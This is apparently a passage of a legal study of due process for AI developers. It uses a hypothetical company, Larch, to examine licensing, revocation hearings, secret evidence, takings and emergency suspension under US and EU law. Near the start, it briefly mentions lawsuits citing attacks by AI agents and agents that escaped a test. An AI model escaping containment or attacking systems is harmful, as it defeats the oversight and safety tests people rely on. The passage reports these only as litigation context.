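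OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Similar failures elsewhere wouldn't excuse OpenAI if Bonta proves the case, but they are a good reason for the state to hold OpenAI's competitors to the same standard. The stronger safeguards could also affect the court's order, since a judge has less reason to require changes the company has already made.

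Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had asked the same court for much more. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on recent attacks by AI agents and on the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. The plaintiffs argue that the developers don't fully understand their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

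The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, and it can't collect civil penalties. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet the loss requirement if it spent its own resources responding to the practice. The nonprofits may meet it by showing, for example, that they diverted staff to deal with the attacks.

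A court order banning new models will probably be harder to win. A judge would have to define a "new model" and decide what evidence of safety would end the ban, without the technical staff a regulator could hire. Courts usually tailor an injunction to the unlawful conduct the plaintiff has proved, so evidence that agents escaped a test would support an order to isolate future tests more easily than an order to stop all development. A complete ban would also bind only the companies in the case, so Microsoft and the leading Chinese developers could continue training.

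## When does due process protect a developer?

Due process entitles a developer to a hearing only if it has a protected interest in liberty or property. The rule comes from the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth, which binds the states.

### A claim of entitlement

The usual test for property comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year appointment. The university told him it would not rehire him, gave no reason and offered no hearing. Roth believed it was punishing him for criticising the administration. The Court held that the university owed him neither reasons nor a hearing, because his appointment ended on 30 June 1969 and no statute, rule or policy promised him another.

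To have a property interest in a benefit, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it". Wanting the benefit or expecting to get it is not enough, however much is at stake. The claim must come from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute or a contract. A tenured teacher at the same university would have had one, because Wisconsin law let the state dismiss tenured teachers only for cause. The size of the loss matters later, when a court uses a balancing test to decide how much procedure to require.

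A developer's protection therefore depends largely on how much discretion the licensing law leaves to officials. If an agency must license any model that passes three specified tests, a developer whose model passes them has a claim to a license. The developer probably has no such claim if the agency may license whatever it thinks is in the public interest.

### Before, during and after a licence

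Suppose Congress passes a licensing law while Larch is still planning its run. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat AI licensing, Mark and Scher (2025) doubt that a developer has a protected interest before its model exists. But they warn that money already spent on design could create an expectation of one. Under *Roth*, spending alone shouldn't be enough. If Larch has paid $20 million for a design and the agency refuses it permission to train, Larch still owns the design and never had a claim to that permission.

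Once Larch has trained the model and applied to release it, its position may improve. In a footnote, the Supreme Court recalled a 1926 case about a tax board whose rules made certain professionals eligible to practise before it. The board had discretion to turn applicants away, but the Court said the eligibility rules gave an applicant a claim that the board could reject only after notice and a hearing. That remark didn't decide the case, and the Court has since pointed out that it has never held that applicants for a benefit have the same protection as people already receiving it. Larch would have a good argument under a law with fixed tests, but a poor one under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, which let the agency choose both the scoring method and the pass mark.

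Larch's claim is strongest while it holds a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence without due process. The terms of the licence still matter. In *Bishop v. Wood* (1976), the Court held that a policeman classed as a "permanent employee" had no property interest in his job, because local law allowed the city to dismiss him at will. A court might likewise find no property interest in an AI licence that officials could revoke for any reason.

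If the licence has expired and the law leaves renewal to the agency's discretion, Larch is in Roth's position, but two other rules could protect it. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, decided the same day as *Roth*, a teacher with ten years in a state college system had no formal tenure. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should have a chance to prove that the college's own practices amounted to tenure. Larch could make a similar argument if the agency's guidance told developers to count on renewal and the agency had always granted it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, may help more. It keeps a federal licence for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a complete renewal application that the holder filed on time. Larch would then lose its licence on the expiry date only if it applied late or if Congress had exempted AI licences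 from the rule.

Mark and Scher advise legislators to state exactly when a developer's entitlement begins, and to prefer licences that lapse unless renewed, since an indefinite licence creates an indefinite entitlement. A clear starting point helps developers as well as the government, because Larch can then decide how much to spend before it has any protection. Short licences mainly help the government. An agency could get rid of a troublesome developer by letting its licence expire without comment. But short licences also have a sound justification, because officials may learn within two years that a licensed model is more dangerous than they thought. A law could set an expiry date and list the conditions for renewal, so that officials could reconsider the risk and a developer that met the conditions would have a claim to the next licence.

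### Can a legislature define the protection away?

If statutes create the property, a legislature might try to write a licence without a right to a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) bars the most direct way of doing this. James Loudermill, a school security guard, had stated on his job application that he had no felony convictions. Eleven months later the school board found a conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without letting him respond. He later said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour.

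Ohio law protected employees like Loudermill from dismissal without cause, but it provided for a hearing only afterwards. The other school board in the case argued that an employee who accepted the job protection also had to accept the limited procedure. Three justices had supported this theory in 1974, writing that an employee must take "the bitter with the sweet". The Court rejected it in *Loudermill*, holding that a legislature may decline to create a property interest, but once it has created one, the Constitution determines the procedure for taking it away.

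Suppose a statute gives Larch a two-year licence that officials can revoke only if the model is dangerous, but says they can do so without hearing from Larch first. The limit on revocation gives Larch a property interest in the licence, and the statute can't remove its right to due process by denying it a hearing. Nor could the agency easily avoid a hearing by claiming that Larch lied on its application and so was never entitled to the licence. Loudermill's employer made that argument about his job, and the Supreme Court called it a "retrospective fiction" because he had in fact held the job.

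The objection is still partly right, because Congress could make every AI licence revocable at will. Larch would then probably have no property interest, so *Loudermill* would not help. Commercial pressure may be the better protection against such a law. Few investors would pay $144 million for a training run if an official could cancel the right to sell the result on a whim, so a government that wants a domestic AI industry has a reason to offer firmer terms. Even if the licence were revocable at will, officials would violate the separate guarantee of equal protection if they treated Larch worse than similar companies for no rational reason. But Mark and Scher think developers will rarely win on this ground, and they advise regulators to document each company's failures.

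### Official stigma and the loss of a legal right

A developer without a property interest may have a liberty interest instead. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the police chief of Hartford, Wisconsin, had posted notices in every liquor shop in town forbidding anyone to sell or give alcohol to a local woman for a year. State law allowed this for people whose "excessive drinking" endangered themselves or others, and it didn't require the chief to warn her or hear her side. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a public label this degrading required notice and a chance to answer.

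Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court limited that ruling. Police had sent about 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had been arrested but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge soon afterwards. The Court held that damage to reputation is not, by itself, a loss of liberty or property. The woman in Hartford had also lost the legal right to buy liquor "in common with the rest of the citizenry". Lawyers call this combination of reputational damage and a lost legal right "stigma-plus".

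Justice Brennan objected in dissent that police could now brand innocent people as criminals without a trial. Legal scholars also criticized the rule, and Mitnick's law review article on the doctrine quotes descriptions such as "startling" and "most peculiar". The Court nevertheless extended the rule in *Siegert v. Gilley* (1991), where a government psychologist lost a new post because of a damning letter from his former supervisor.

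*Constantineau* suits a developer that never needed a licence. Where no licensing law exists, Larch can sell its model as freely as any other company. If an official declares the model a threat to national security and forbids hospitals to buy it, Larch suffers a public accusation and loses a freedom that its competitors keep. If the official only makes the accusation, and the hospitals then choose to cancel their contracts, Larch probably has no due process claim, even if it loses as much money. Lower courts have to apply this distinction, though it looks artificial in a market where one official's remark can frighten off large customers.

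Companies as well as individuals have won due process cases based on a liberty interest. In 1980 a federal appeals court ruled for a dairy that had lost military contracts after officers decided, without telling the company, that it lacked integrity. Anthropic's supply chain cases, described in a later section, also involve a liberty interest.

An order that makes no accusation is harder to challenge in this way. An is-informed letter, for example, could restrict Larch's exports without criticising the company. Larch could argue that the order interferes with its freedom to carry on an ordinary occupation, which the Constitution protects. But courts generally look for exclusion from a whole line of work, and Larch could still sell at home. The Supreme Court also said in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about tea imports, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.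 Larch would do better to point to property it already has, such as existing contracts.

Winning a stigma-plus claim may not restore the lost business. The Supreme Court explained in *Roth* that the hearing is meant to let people clear their names, and that the employer may then turn them down for some other reason. Larch might disprove a charge of dishonesty and still lose the contract.

### General rules and orders against one company

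Even a developer with a clear property interest usually has no right to a hearing before a legislature changes the law for everyone. Two tax cases from Denver explain why.

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among neighbouring landowners. It invited written objections, then confirmed the charges without a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the city could decide to pave the street without individual hearings. But it ruled that when officials decide how much each owner must pay, written objections alone are not enough, and each owner must have a chance to present argument, "however brief", and evidence.

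The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915) concerned an order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A landowner complained that it had been given no chance to be heard first. Justice Holmes replied that government could not function if everyone affected by a general rule had a right to argue against it individually. He accepted that such rules can ruin people, but said that people are protected by their power over those who make the rules. He distinguished *Londoner*, in which the city had charged a few people on individual grounds.

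If Congress banned the release of any model trained with more than 10^27 operations, Larch would have no constitutional right to a hearing before the vote. If an agency then decided that Larch's model had crossed that threshold, or that its safeguards had failed, it would be judging facts about one company, so Larch could ask to be heard. If the agency wanted to lower the threshold for everyone, the Administrative Procedure Act would normally require it to publish a proposal and invite comments, but Larch couldn't insist on its own hearing.

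This distinction is harder to apply to frontier AI because so few companies train the largest models. A rule for "all developers" above a high threshold might apply to only four. The small number alone shouldn't make it an individual order, since the rule still applies to any company that crosses the threshold. But a court might treat it as one if its details describe one developer's model and no plausible future model.

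### If releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment can require extra safeguards even if a developer has no claim to a licence. Officials who restrict speech directly may have to hold a hearing first, even if a court later finds that the law doesn't protect that speech. This would help Larch if releasing a model counts as speech.

The best-known precedent on code is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote as a graduate student. The government required an export licence before he could put the source code online. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each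 other. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's decision binds no court.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and read *Bernstein* as denying object code protection. The panel left that question open, so precedent supports their comparison less than they suggest.

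There is also a serious case that the First Amendment protects models. A model's main function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive aspects are hard to separate. The Supreme Court protects abstract paintings and instrumental music, which carry no message that can be put into words. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it also treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech. Researchers who publish weights do so partly to let others study them. The First Amendment also protects listeners, so users could claim that a ban on a model denies them information or a means of expressing themselves. Mark and Scher accept that text a person creates with a model is probably that person's speech. However, in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

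The argument for protection seems stronger for published weights than for a model on Larch's own servers, because publishing lets others examine the weights.

If a court did find that release was speech, licensing could still be lawful. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censorship procedure lacked three required safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any delay before the court rules must be brief and fixed in advance, and the court must decide promptly.

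These safeguards would change the timetable of an AI licence. The 2024 draft left Larch to challenge a refusal, but under *Freedman* the agency would have to go to court itself, and soon. It could block publication of the weights in the meantime, which makes sense because nobody can undo a release. If the White House's review were compulsory and the model were speech, the review would be very hard to defend, because it has no published limit on extensions and no route of appeal.

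The full *Freedman* procedure might not apply, though. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme for events in parks didn't need it, because officials weren't judging what anyone would say. A rule that Larch must secure its weights is similarly neutral. A test of whether the model explains how to make a biological weapon looks more like a judgment about content. Mark and Scher expect some safety tests to count as judgments about content and so need a compelling justification, which they think national security can supply. They therefore advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection and build in clear standards and quick court review. That is sensible even if weights turn out not to be speech, since Larch would otherwise wait months for a decision with no deadline.

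### Foreign developers

A foreign developer's due process protection depends largely on whether it has property or a presence in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court repeated that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights on its own website could therefore struggle to claim a right to a hearing before the US government restricts its model. Its American users might have a better claim, because in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by post.

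An American subsidiary has much more protection. The president once ordered an American company with Chinese owners to sell, on security grounds, wind-farm projects it had bought near a naval site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the company had property under state law and that the government should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

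The right to be heard is broader in European law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives it to every person before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them, so Larch could answer the European Commission without first proving a property interest.

### Compensation for a taking

Even if a hearing satisfies due process, a developer that loses the right to deploy its model may seek compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher note that restricting a model's release might trigger this requirement because developers invest large sums in their models.

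If officials seized the weights, as the 2024 draft would have allowed the president to do in an emergency, Larch would have a fairly strong claim to compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government must pay when it takes physical possession of a farmer's raisins, just as it must when it takes land. Weights are less tangible than raisins, but Larch could argue that it had lost possession of them in the same way.

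A ban on release is different because Larch keeps the weights. Courts then usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Safety regulation often survives this test. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer had built his brewery when beer was legal, and prohibition destroyed about three-quarters of its value. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because a state may stop a use of property that it considers harmful to the public. A developer that invests today, after years of public debate about licensing, would also struggle to claim that regulation was a surprise.

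Losing the licence itself may not count as a taking either. In *Conti v. United States* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to compensate a fisherman for the loss of a swordfish permit, partly because he had never been allowed to sell it. If Larch's licence were not transferable, Larch probably would not be compensated for losing it, though due process would still entitle the company to a hearing before the government revoked it.

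## What notice and hearing come before revocation?

Suppose a developer, Larch, holds a federal deployment licence that officials can revoke only if its model is unsafe. A government laboratory reports that the model gives untrained people dangerous help with biology. Larch replies that the laboratory tested the model without the filters included in the customer version. The licence is a protected interest, so except in an emergency, the Constitution requires some procedure before the agency revokes it. Usually that means written notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. Whether Larch can also call witnesses and cross-examine the laboratory's staff depends mainly on the licensing statute.

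### The Mathews test

American courts use the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is due. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote that he seemed to have recovered, gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He answered that the agency had misdescribed one of his conditions, but it ended his benefits anyway. He sued to get a full hearing before his benefits ended, rather than the one available afterwards.

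The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose and for how long
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much further procedure would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required something close to a trial before officials cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. Disability benefits, by contrast, didn't depend on financial need. Decisions about them were usually based on doctors' written reports, and claimants could see their files and respond. The Court also considered the cost of holding more hearings and of paying ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that the Eldridges had lost their home and that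 the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

Larch has more at stake than Eldridge did in one respect. Eldridge would have received back payments if he had won later, but Larch would probably recover nothing for lost sales, because the federal government is generally immune from damages claims over mistaken regulatory decisions. In Eldridge's time, more than a year passed between the end of benefits and a decision after a hearing. If Larch had Anthropic's revenue from the third quarter of 2026, a year without sales would cost it $68 billion. A large company can live on its reserves, though, unlike a welfare recipient. A start-up with a single model could go bankrupt before it won its case.

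The second factor matters most in a dispute about safety tests. Test results, like medical reports, are technical and written down, so a judge may learn more from the data than from watching a witness. But the Court trusted medical reports because they were "routine, standard, and unbiased", and AI safety tests are not yet routine or standard. Their results can depend on the wording of the prompts, the tools the model could use, whether its filters were on and who graded the answers.

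Even a fairly accurate test can produce many mistaken revocations if few models are unsafe. Suppose a test flags 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and that 50 of 1,000 licensed models are unsafe. The test flags 45 unsafe models and about 48 safe ones, so an agency that revoked a licence after every failure would be wrong more often than right. Suppose a second laboratory then retests the flagged models, with the same error rates but mistakes unrelated to the first laboratory's. About 41 unsafe models and 2 safe ones would fail both tests. The retest would prevent about 45 wrongful revocations but let four or five more unsafe models through. Two laboratories that use the same prompts may make the same mistakes, so the second should design its own test.

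A chance to reply can also correct a simple misunderstanding. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the federal trial court for the Northern District of California applied *Mathews* to an AI developer. An under secretary had written that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government didn't dispute this. The judge concluded that the company could have cleared up the point if officials had raised it beforehand.

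The government's interest is stronger in Larch's case than it was in Eldridge's. A hearing for Eldridge would have cost money, but a hearing for Larch may leave the public exposed to a dangerous model until the hearing ends. The agency has less reason to revoke the whole licence before hearing Larch's side if it can reduce the danger in the meantime, for example by having Larch stop its model from answering advanced biology questions.

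On balance, *Mathews* supports giving Larch the test data and a chance to reply in writing before revocation. The case for an oral hearing is stronger if the dispute is about honesty, for example if the agency says Larch hid an earlier failed test. In *Goldberg*, the Court considered written statements a poor basis for deciding whom to believe.

Mark and Scher, who call the due process concerns for AI licensing "negligible", are right that a legislature can meet these requirements fairly easily. But officials who skip notice can still lose in court, as the Defense Department did twice in August 2026.

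### What Bell and Loudermill required

Bell, a Georgia clergyman, drove between three rural communities for his ministry. In 1968 a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000 for her injuries. He was uninsured, so Georgia told him to deposit $5,000 or lose his driver's licence. The state gave him the hearing he asked for but refused to consider whether the accident was his fault.

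In *Bell v. Burson*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a hearing that left out an essential issue was inadequate. Fault was such an issue under Georgia's own law, because a driver cleared by a court could keep his licence. Before suspending the licence, the state had to determine whether there was a reasonable possibility that a court would order Bell to pay, but it didn't have to hold a full trial about the accident.

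Larch could rely on this decision if the agency limited the hearing to whether the laboratory had recorded a failing score. The law in this example allows revocation only if the model is unsafe, so the agency must also consider Larch's argument that a score from testing without filters is weak evidence about the model customers use.

*Loudermill* concerned both the security guard with the undisclosed conviction and Richard Donnelly, a bus mechanic whom a different Ohio school board fired for failing an eye test. Donnelly also said his board hadn't let him respond before firing him.

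The U.S. Supreme Court required that, before dismissal, an employee receive notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence and a chance to respond in person or in writing. This early hearing need only determine whether there are reasonable grounds for the charges, and a full hearing to settle the dispute can follow the dismissal.

A reply can be useful even if nobody disputes the basic facts. Loudermill had a conviction, but he could argue that he hadn't lied about it and that dismissal was too harsh. A referee later recommended reinstating him, though the civil service commission upheld the dismissal. Larch might similarly accept the test result and argue that the agency should restrict biology questions instead of revoking the licence.

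The commission took about nine months to decide Loudermill's appeal, and the Court held that this was not too long in itself. Justice Marshall wanted employees to be able to cross-examine witnesses before dismissal, because they could go months without pay if the law didn't guarantee a quick decision afterwards. His argument is persuasive for AI, where a model may be out of date after nine months. A licensing law should therefore either provide a full hearing before revocation or require one within weeks afterwards.

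The Court also suggested that an employer who thinks an employee is dangerous can suspend him with pay. A regulator is unlikely to compensate Larch for lost revenue, but it can come close to the same result by restricting only the dangerous ability.

### Written notice under section 558(c)

The Administrative Procedure Act adds to the constitutional minimum. The Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, defines a licence broadly enough to include a registration, a certificate and a statutory exemption. Its rules on licences would therefore apply to a federal register of AI developers if Congress created one. A developer that officials removed from the register could rely on those rules even though it never had to apply for approval.

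Section 558(c) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code provides the main protection. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify doing so. It must also give the holder an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance". Larch could try to demonstrate compliance by showing that the filtered model passes the test. If the model fails, Larch could achieve compliance by repairing the filter. The section doesn't specify how long Larch has to do either.

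An agency can omit these steps in two cases. The first is a wilful breach, for example if Larch knowingly gave the laboratory a safer model than the one it sold. The second is when public health, interest or safety requires faster action. "Public interest" could cover almost any AI case, so a licensing law should define it more narrowly. Either exception removes only the rights under section 558(c), so Larch would keep its constitutional right to notice and a reply unless there was also an emergency.

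Section 558(c) applies only to federal agencies, so a developer facing a state regulator must rely on state law. Michigan's *Administrative Procedures Act of 1969*, for instance, gives licence holders similar notice and a chance to show compliance. Section 558(c) is also of little use to a developer that never needed permission to deploy and so has no licence to revoke. Congress has exempted export controls from the section, so a company that receives an is-informed letter can't insist on a chance to comply first.

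### When the law requires a formal hearing

The Administrative Procedure Act's most demanding procedure applies if the licensing law requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Courts have disagreed about whether it also applies when the law requires only a "hearing". If the law doesn't require a hearing, the agency can usually decide on written submissions, provided it meets the constitutional minimum.

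Sections 556 and 557 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code describe the formal hearing. The agency's leaders or an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within the agency, must preside impartially. Larch can present documents and witnesses, rebut the agency's evidence, and cross-examine witnesses where necessary to establish the facts. For example, its lawyers could ask the laboratory's staff why they had switched the filters off. The decision must rest on the evidence in the record and give reasons on every important issue. Larch's competitors can't lobby the decision-maker in private.

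Unless Congress provides otherwise, the agency has the burden of proof when it seeks to revoke a licence. USLegal's *Burdens of Proof in Adjudicative Hearings* notes that the Supreme Court interpreted "burden of proof" in 1994 as the burden of persuasion. Larch therefore keeps its licence if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Section 554, which Open Casebook reproduces, keeps investigators out of the decision. An employee who investigated Larch can appear as a witness or as counsel but can't advise the judge privately. This rule doesn't apply to first applications or to the agency's own leaders. A regulator with only a few experts in biological risk would have to plan for the rule by keeping at least one of them out of the investigation.

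Formal hearings can be slow, and a developer with a large legal budget could prolong one while its model stays on the market. That is a good reason to set deadlines, but not to abandon cross-examination. Written submissions should be enough, though, for a temporary limit on one of the model's abilities.

### Secret evidence

The agency may have evidence it can't safely show Larch. Showing Larch an intelligence report might expose a source inside a terrorist group that uses the model, and the questions in a safety test may be classified. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has addressed this problem in a line of decisions, most recently *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026).

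This line of cases began with *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), which concerned two organisations that the State Department had designated as a single foreign terrorist organisation. The court held that once the Secretary of State had tentatively decided to designate them, she had to notify them, disclose the unclassified material she meant to use and let them respond at least in writing. She could keep the classified material secret, but she could postpone notice until after the designation only if she showed a specific need in that case.

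In *Ralls*, the 2014 wind-farm case, the court applied the same rule to a presidential order and again let the government withhold classified information.

Hesai is a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for vehicles. In January 2024 the Defense Department put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which barred it from certain government contracts. After Hesai sued, the department withdrew the listing in October and relisted the company the same day on partly new grounds, without first showing it the new evidence. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit agreed with Hesai that this violated due process.

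The government argued that a company with advance warning might hide its ownership or move assets into new firms. The court accepted that a specific risk of this kind could justify acting before giving notice. But Hesai was a publicly traded company that had already been on the list for months, and the government couldn't explain what a second warning would have led it to hide.

The government also argued that the missing notice did no harm, because Hesai hadn't identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. The court refused to assume that a reply would have been useless, since Hesai couldn't answer the new grounds before the decision became final.

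Hesai won its case but stayed on the list, because the court sent the matter back to the department without cancelling the designation. The court had done the same in the 2001 case because of the government's security concerns. The department had also put Hesai on a new list in June 2026. If a court treated Larch the same way, Larch could win its case and still be unable to sell its model while the agency held the hearing it should have held earlier.

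Under these decisions, an agency can weaken Larch's right to reply by classifying more of the evidence against it. If the whole case rested on a classified benchmark, such as the one President Trump ordered in 2026, Larch might learn little more than that its model had failed. In *Al Haramain* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Treasury Department should have tried to reduce this kind of unfairness, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance see the evidence.

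A summary would be especially useful for AI tests. The agency could disclose the model version it tested, the settings, the general ability tested, the number of questions and the score without revealing any of the questions. That would be enough for Larch to discover that the laboratory had used the wrong version or left the filters off.

### Rights against the European Commission

If the European Commission wants a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, Article 94 of the AI Act gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The provider normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission takes the measure. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings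 and let the provider respond. Article 101 also requires the Commission to adopt detailed procedural rules for fines.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their file, subject to protections for confidentiality and business secrets. In competition cases, EU courts have held that the file includes documents that might help the company, even if the Commission doesn't rely on them. *Hesai* requires an American agency to disclose only the unclassified material it intends to use. If a second official test had cleared Larch's model and the regulator had ignored it, Larch would have a clearer right to see that test under EU law than under US law.

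European courts are also stricter about evidence that officials keep from the judges. In the *Kadi* case of 2013, the EU's Court of Justice held that if an authority won't give the court its evidence, the judges must decide on the disclosed material alone. EU judges can examine secret evidence that the person can't see, but they must consider whether the person could be given a summary. American judges can read classified evidence privately and rely on it without a summary.

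American law is also better in that an agency's investigators can't help decide the case in a formal hearing, whereas the European Commission both investigates the provider and makes the decision. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU courts, normally within two months. The measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

### A timetable for one revocation

The timetable below is for Larch's disputed biology test. It assumes that the danger is serious but not immediate, that Larch's breach wasn't wilful and that Congress has required a decision on the record. Almost all of the deadlines are recommendations, not legal requirements.

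| Day | What happens | Required by law | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agency notifies Larch, which blocks advanced biology questions | Written notice of the facts | The temporary block |
| 8 | Larch receives the evidence | Unclassified evidence the agency relies on, before the final decision | Test settings and logs; a summary of any classified test |
| 31 | Larch finishes its reply or repairs | A chance to show or achieve compliance | A retest by a second laboratory |
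| 38 | The agency drops the case or files charges | Notice of the charges | An explanation of why a restriction would not be enough |
| 52 | An administrative law judge hears the case | An impartial hearing, with cross-examination where necessary | An independent technical adviser whose advice both sides can see |
| 66 | The judge issues a decision | Written findings and reasons | Separate findings on the test's accuracy and the right remedy |
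| 76 | The head of the agency decides any appeal | A decision based on the record | A ruling within 10 days |
| 90 | Revocation takes effect unless a court delays it | No general waiting period | 14 days for Larch to ask a court for a delay |
| 180 | A court decides the case | Judicial review if Larch seeks it | A fast-track deadline |

The agency has to prove that the model is probably unsafe. One reason for this rule is that Larch already satisfied the agency when it obtained the licence. Critics may say that Larch should have to prove its model safe, because Larch knows it best and the public would suffer from a mistake. A reasonable compromise would leave the burden on the agency but require Larch to hand over its own test results. If Larch refused, the judge could assume that the results were unfavourable.

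A hearing on day 52 is ambitious but possible, because Larch will have had the main evidence for more than six weeks. For comparison, the Illinois driving-licence law that the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Dixon v. Love* (1977) required officials to schedule a hearing within 20 days of a driver's request, though the hearing itself could take place later.

The temporary block on biology questions makes this timetable safe enough to follow. Suppose Larch has Anthropic's revenue and earns 3% of it from customers who need advanced biology. Blocking those questions for 90 days would cost Larch about $500 million, while suspending the whole model would cost it more than $16 billion. If Larch refused to apply the block, the agency would need legal authority to impose it and should give Larch a few days to respond. If the block didn't work, the agency would have a much stronger case for suspending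 the model before the hearing.

Larch's best chance to dispute the science is before the administrative law judge. A reviewing court would usually ask only whether substantial evidence supported the agency's findings and whether its reasoning was sound. The court could uphold a revocation even if its judges would have read the test results differently.

The court could also delay the revocation until it had decided the case. In *Jennings v. Mahoney* (1971), a Utah driver argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the state had suspended her licence without the procedure that *Bell* required. Her case was weaker than Bell's because a state court had already put the suspension on hold and given her a hearing. A court could similarly let Larch keep selling the model until judgment, on condition that it left the biology block in place.

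## When can a government suspend a model without a hearing first?

Larch could keep its model on the market for 90 days because the danger was serious but not immediate. When the danger is immediate, American courts let officials act first and hear the company afterwards, if the officials have good evidence and hold the hearing soon. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline within hours. The court decisions on emergency action offer a way to judge how it did so.

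### What the emergency cases require

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry had gone bad and told a warehouse company to hand them over for destruction. When the company refused, the city blocked deliveries to and from the warehouse. The company argued that frozen poultry could safely stay in storage until a court had examined it. The Supreme Court left that judgement to the legislature and let the city destroy unfit food without a hearing first, because somebody might otherwise eat it. The owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been sound. Larch couldn't count on damages from the federal government, so it would need a later hearing that could put its model back on sale.

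In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), a Chicago truck driver lost his licence after repeated speeding convictions. The revocation took effect three days after Illinois notified him. The Court upheld it because he had already had a chance to contest each charge in court, which left little for a hearing before the revocation to decide, and because the state needed to get unsafe drivers off the road. Illinois also allowed hardship relief for people who drove for a living.

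In 1976, New York suspended the harness-horse trainer John Barchi for 15 days after one of his horses raced and then tested positive for a stimulant. He said he knew nothing about it, and two lie-detector tests supported him. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the positive drug test justified suspending him before a full hearing. New York still lost because its law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

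In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days after that. The Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days, largely because the grand jury had already found probable cause. It also said that officials who act before a hearing must have an important public interest at stake, a real need for speed and substantial assurance that the action isn't baseless.

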